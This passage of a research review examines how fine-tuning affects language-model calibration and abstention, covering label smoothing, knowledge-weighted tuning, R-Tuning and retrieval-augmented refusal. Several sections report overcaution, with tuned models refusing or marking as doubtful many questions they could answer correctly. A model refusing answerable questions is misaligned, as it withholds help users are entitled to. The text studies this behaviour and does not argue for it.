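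The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT, since the tuned versions had also gone through later training stages. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two other studies that attribute the problem to those stages. One found that reward models favour confident answers even when those answers are wrong, and the other found that preference training concentrates probability on a single preferred answer.

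### How much depends on the dataset

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) isolated the effect of SFT in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*. They fine-tuned three base models on each of three public instruction datasets and measured expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU. Each cell below lists the ECE after ordinary SFT, then after SFT with label smoothing, a change to the loss.

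| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Huang and colleagues conclude from released models, each tuned on different data, that instruction tuning leads to overconfidence regardless of the dataset. In their own experiment, however, the choice of dataset mattered a good deal for some models. With ordinary SFT, Llama's ECE was three times as high after Alpaca as after OpenHermes, and Mistral's was nearly twice as high, while Gemma's hardly varied. The datasets differ in so many ways that the experiment can't show which property is responsible. It also gives no ECE for the base models on the same test, so it can't show how much each dataset worsened calibration.

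*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested how SFT affects a model's ability to rank its outputs, meaning whether the outputs it is more confident in are also better. It fine-tuned six models for translation, question answering or mathematics and applied 12 measures of confidence to each. Ranking got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104. These results don't show whether SFT improves calibration, because a model can rank its outputs well and still be far too confident in all of them.

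The even split may also come from how the study scored entropy. Two of its measures are average token probability and average token entropy, which is low when the model concentrates its probability on few tokens. High probability and low entropy both indicate confidence, so the two measures ought to improve or worsen together. But in all 18 combinations of model and task, their figures have opposite signs and similar sizes, such as +0.626 and −0.638 for the small model BART on reading questions. If the study counted high entropy as high confidence, roughly half of the results would be negative regardless of the effect of SFT. The split is therefore weak evidence that SFT is harmless to calibration, though the study's advice to re-test a confidence measure after fine-tuning is sound either way.

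### Why smoothing the loss helps

Ordinary SFT never rewards a model for being less than certain of a target. Raising the target's probability from 99% to 99.9% still lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing. Label smoothing changes this by moving a small share $\beta$ of each target's weight onto all the tokens in the vocabulary equally:

$$L = -(1-\beta)\log p(y) - \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k)$$

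Here $y$ is the correct token and $K$ is the size of the vocabulary. For example, with a vocabulary of four tokens and $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Huang and colleagues used, the correct token has a weight of 0.925 and each of the others 0.025. The model's loss is lowest, at 0.349, when it gives the correct token a probability of 92.5% and splits the rest evenly. At 99.9%, the loss rises to 0.601 because the model gives the other tokens far too little probability.

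A cap of that kind would help only slightly on its own. With a realistic vocabulary the cap is about 90%, and Gemma 2's average confidence after ordinary SFT on the Tulu mixture was already below that, at about 87% (if all of its ECE came from overconfidence), though it was right only 53% of the time. Smoothing brought that average down to within about two points of its accuracy. Huang and colleagues show that the extra term penalises the gap between the score of the highest-scoring token and the scores of the rest. The evidence for one answer can outweigh this penalty on a familiar question, but presumably can't on an unfamiliar one, so the probabilities there stay spread out.

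Smoothing lowered ECE for every model and dataset on all three of the team's tests, and accuracy barely changed. It needs the scores of every token in the vocabulary, which takes a lot of memory, but the researchers wrote code that cut this step's memory use from 28,000 MB to 1,164 MB in one test.

The benefit was much smaller for the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Huang and colleagues explain this with a bound on how confident such models can be. A model's token scores can grow only with the square root of its hidden size (the length of its internal vectors), and a large vocabulary spreads the probability over more tokens. A small model with a large vocabulary may therefore be unable to become overconfident, which would leave smoothing nothing to correct. But Gemma 2 2B, with a vocabulary of 256,000 and a hidden size of only 2,304, was the most overconfident model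 in the table. The researchers attribute this to a design feature that limits Gemma's scores. That may be right, but the bound gives only a maximum, so it doesn't predict how confident a given model will be.

Smoothing also treats every example alike, so it cannot lower confidence specifically on guesses. Huang and colleagues did not test whether it changes a model's stated confidence or how often the model abstains.

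### The trouble with facts the model already knows

The guessing view implies that models should be trained on facts they already know, and the experiments on knowledge-aligned data support this as a way to reduce hallucination. But such training may harm calibration. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that training on already known facts keeps raising a model's confidence after its accuracy has stopped improving.

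The arithmetic that produced 10% "Jeddah" from 10% bad targets may explain why. Suppose a model is equally confident in its favourite answer to every question. If that answer matches the target in 60% of the training examples, minimising the loss makes the model 60% confident. If a curator removes every example the model gets wrong, its favourite matches the target in all the remaining examples, and the loss keeps falling as its confidence rises towards 100%. On new questions, where its favourite is still right only 60% of the time, its ECE then approaches 0.40.

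Accuracy doesn't move during any of this, because the model's favourite answers stay the same.

A real model can vary its confidence from question to question, so the effect should be weaker than this calculation suggests. The calculation still shows that the filter removes every example where the model's first choice was wrong. Unfamiliar facts provide such examples only until the model memorises them. After that, its first choice matches the target again, and the examples no longer train it to be less confident. Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly, and that most of the harm occurs as they learn them. If the calculation is right, a few passes over a mix of familiar and unfamiliar facts might therefore provide most of the calibration benefit with little loss of accuracy.

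Neither Becker and colleagues nor Newman and colleagues reported calibration for their knowledge-aligned models, so the size of the conflict in practice is unknown. The models trained on false answers moved towards overconfidence internally, but their calibration wasn't tested either. An experiment could train one base model on known facts, on unknown facts and on a natural mixture, each with and without smoothing, and measure all three signals. Smoothing only the known examples would also be useful, because the loss pushes hardest towards certainty on those examples without improving accuracy.

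Another way to match confidence to accuracy is to write the confidence into the target answer. If a model names Sauvestre in four attempts out of ten, the target could be "Probably Stephen Sauvestre, but I'm only about 40% sure". According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Stephanie Lin and colleagues showed in 2022 that fine-tuning can teach a model to state probabilities that track its accuracy. Such targets directly train the confidence a model states, but they might do little to make its token probabilities match its accuracy, because the target still contains the name.

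### "I don't know" targets

R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the standard early method for training a model to express uncertainty about questions it can't answer. The developer asks the model every training question and adds an expression of uncertainty to the target answers for those it gets wrong. Kang and colleagues found with trivia that such targets have to be paired with questions the model can't answer.

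The weakness of R-Tuning is that it doubts too much. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) compared it with a more graded method, knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model:

1. The model answers each training question five times, with a different set of three solved examples each time.
2. Another model judges the answers, and the share that are right becomes the question's knowledge score $k$.
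3. Each example gets a weight in the loss of $(5k+1)/6$, so a fact that the model always gets right counts six times as much as one it never does.
4. If the score is zero, the developer adds a special "I don't know" token after the correct answer.

When asked where the host of the quiz show *Pressure Pad* was born, the ordinary SFT model wrongly answered "Glasgow, Scotland". The knowledge-weighted model gave the same answer but added the token. This is closer to hedging than to abstaining, since the user still sees an answer, and a developer can switch the token off.

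The table shows how often each method marked its answers as doubtful on general, medical and scientific questions. The figures for wrong answers are derived from the study's other results.

| Test | Correct answers marked: R-Tuning | Correct answers marked: knowledge-weighted | Wrong answers marked: R-Tuning | Wrong answers marked: knowledge-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | 50% | 11% | 90% | 56% |
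| MedQA (medical) | 75% | 22% | 90% | 51% |
| SciQ (science) | 44% | 4% | 74% | 22% |

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* presents the large fall in needless doubt as its main result. The R-Tuned model doubted three-quarters of its correct medical answers, so its doubt gave users little information. But the knowledge-weighted model also gave far more wrong answers without a warning than the R-Tuned model did. It was still better at separating right from wrong on the general and medical questions. On the science questions, it may only have been more reluctant to use the token. Even there, most of R-Tuning's extra doubt fell on correct answers. In every hundred answers, it marked about 26 more correct ones and about 18 more wrong ones than the newer method did.

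The weighting explains part of the reluctance. Every example that carries the token has a knowledge score of zero, so it counts only a sixth as much as an example of a well-known fact. When the researchers gave all examples equal weight, the share of correct medical answers marked as doubtful rose from 22% to 42%. A developer could therefore adjust the weight to make the model more or less cautious, depending on how harmful a missed error would be.

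In such targets, adding the token after the answer worked better than replacing the answer with it, perhaps because the model can judge an answer better once it has written it. Weighting alone raised average accuracy from 38.0% to 39.2%, but weighting plus the token lowered it to 37.0%. Marked answers still counted towards accuracy, so the drop didn't come from the model declining to answer.

None of these figures measures whether the model's token probabilities became better calibrated. The method gives most weight to known facts, and *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* warns about this kind of training. The method may therefore improve one confidence signal and worsen another.

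### Errors that look like knowledge

Teaching a model to abstain assumes that its errors share a feature it can learn to detect. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that many errors have no such feature in common. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure person called Brenda Johnston might give her birthplace as Portland. The same model might give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago because it has so often seen the two names together. In the Obama case, it uses what it has learned about him, much as it would to give a correct answer about him.

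Cheang and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the model and measuring how much its predictions changed. They counted an error as "associated" with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, and gave 3,506 correct answers.

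They then fine-tuned the model to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 that it got right. On new questions, it refused as follows.

| Original answer | Refused after training |
|---|---|
| Unassociated error | 82% |
| Associated error | 28% |
| Correct | 29.5% |

The model refused associated errors no more often than correct answers. It had learned to recognise when it had no relevant knowledge, but it couldn't tell a misleading memory from an accurate one. Training on associated errors instead hardly helped, as the model then refused 33% of new associated errors and only 23.5% of unassociated ones. Probes on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but managed only 0.69 for associated errors. The probability the model assigned to its answer was no better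 than chance at identifying associated errors.

Associated errors are most common on the subjects people ask about most. On the most popular subjects, by Wikipedia page views, the model was right 52% of the time, made associated errors 14% of the time and made unassociated errors 34% of the time. If the refusal rates in the table held for these subjects, the trained model would give about 37 correct answers and 16 wrong ones per 100 questions, and refuse the other 47. The share of answers that are right would rise from 52% to 69%, but the model would refuse 15 questions it had previously answered correctly. About 10 of the 16 remaining errors would be associated, compared with 14 of 48 before training. Users would therefore see more plausible errors, from a model they had often seen admit ignorance.

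These results come from single-fact completions on models from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers chose the threshold that separates the two kinds of error. A curator who tests the base model's knowledge would correctly mark the Obama question as one the model gets wrong, but training it to answer "I don't know" there may teach it little about other questions of the same kind. Training on the correct fact might help more, but each fact would have to be corrected separately.

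### Better refusals, worse calibration

Abstention can also fail when the model works under different conditions from those in its training examples. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, studied assistants that receive retrieved documents along with each question. They used the SliCK grades to decide which questions Qwen2.5-7B knew well enough to answer, and compared several kinds of training:

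- R-Tuning, with "I don't know" targets for unknown questions and no documents;
- training with irrelevant documents in the prompt, where the target was the answer if the model knew it and "I don't know" if it didn't;
- training with relevant and irrelevant documents together, where the target was always the answer.

They measured confidence by how far repeated answers agreed, and calibration by the Brier score, where lower is better.

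| Training | Known questions refused, no documents | Brier score, no documents | Known questions refused, ten irrelevant documents | Brier score, ten irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.245 | 35.5% | 0.325 |
| R-Tuning | 10.5% | 0.191 | 67.8% | 0.408 |
| Irrelevant documents, sometimes refuse | 3.9% | 0.226 | 27.0% | 0.216 |
| Both kinds of document, always answer | 0% | 0.167 | 0% | 0.189 |

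The best-calibrated model in both conditions never refused to answer, and its training targets never included "I don't know". The agreement among its answers was the best guide to whether they were right. A developer could use that agreement to withhold doubtful answers without teaching the model to refuse.

R-Tuning did well without documents but badly with irrelevant ones, where the model refused two-thirds of the questions it could have answered. Only 52% of its refusals were justified, and refusing at random would have been nearly as accurate because the model couldn't answer about half of the test questions. Training with irrelevant documents reduced the problem by teaching the model to keep answering questions it could already answer when the documents were useless. But when one of the ten documents did contain the answer, this model still refused 17% of the questions it could answer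 without documents, while the untrained model refused none.

Zhou and colleagues got their best results by combining the signals. They compared the model's uncertainty with and without the documents, used the model's own knowledge where that seemed firm, and withheld answers only where neither the documents nor that knowledge gave enough support. For the model trained to refuse sometimes, when given ten irrelevant documents, this raised the share of questions handled properly from 62% to 73% and cut needless refusals from 27% to 18%. They chose the thresholds using separate development questions, and a developer would have to repeat this step for each new model.

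### What developers say they do

Developers publish little about how they teach models to express doubt. In 2024, Meta matched Llama 3's examples to the model's existing knowledge. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says that the fine-tuning data includes examples that encourage the model to attribute claims to the text it was given, to hedge and to refuse. It reports that these examples improved scores for factual accuracy without lowering other scores.

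The Gemma report doesn't give the number of such examples or the size of the gain. It lists filters that removed some personal information, unsafe or toxic answers, mistaken statements about the model's own identity, and duplicates. The listed filters don't include a fact-check of the targets or a test of what the base model knows.

Google DeepMind's claim that nothing else got worse is hard to weigh against the over-abstention in the experiments above. Most standard tests give no credit for abstaining, so a model that refused many questions it could answer should score lower, which makes stable scores mildly reassuring. But models have little reason to refuse on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, so its scores would not show whether a model had become too cautious in open conversation. A developer could settle this by taking questions the base model reliably answers correctly and reporting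 how many the finished assistant declines, along with the model's ECE before and after fine-tuning.
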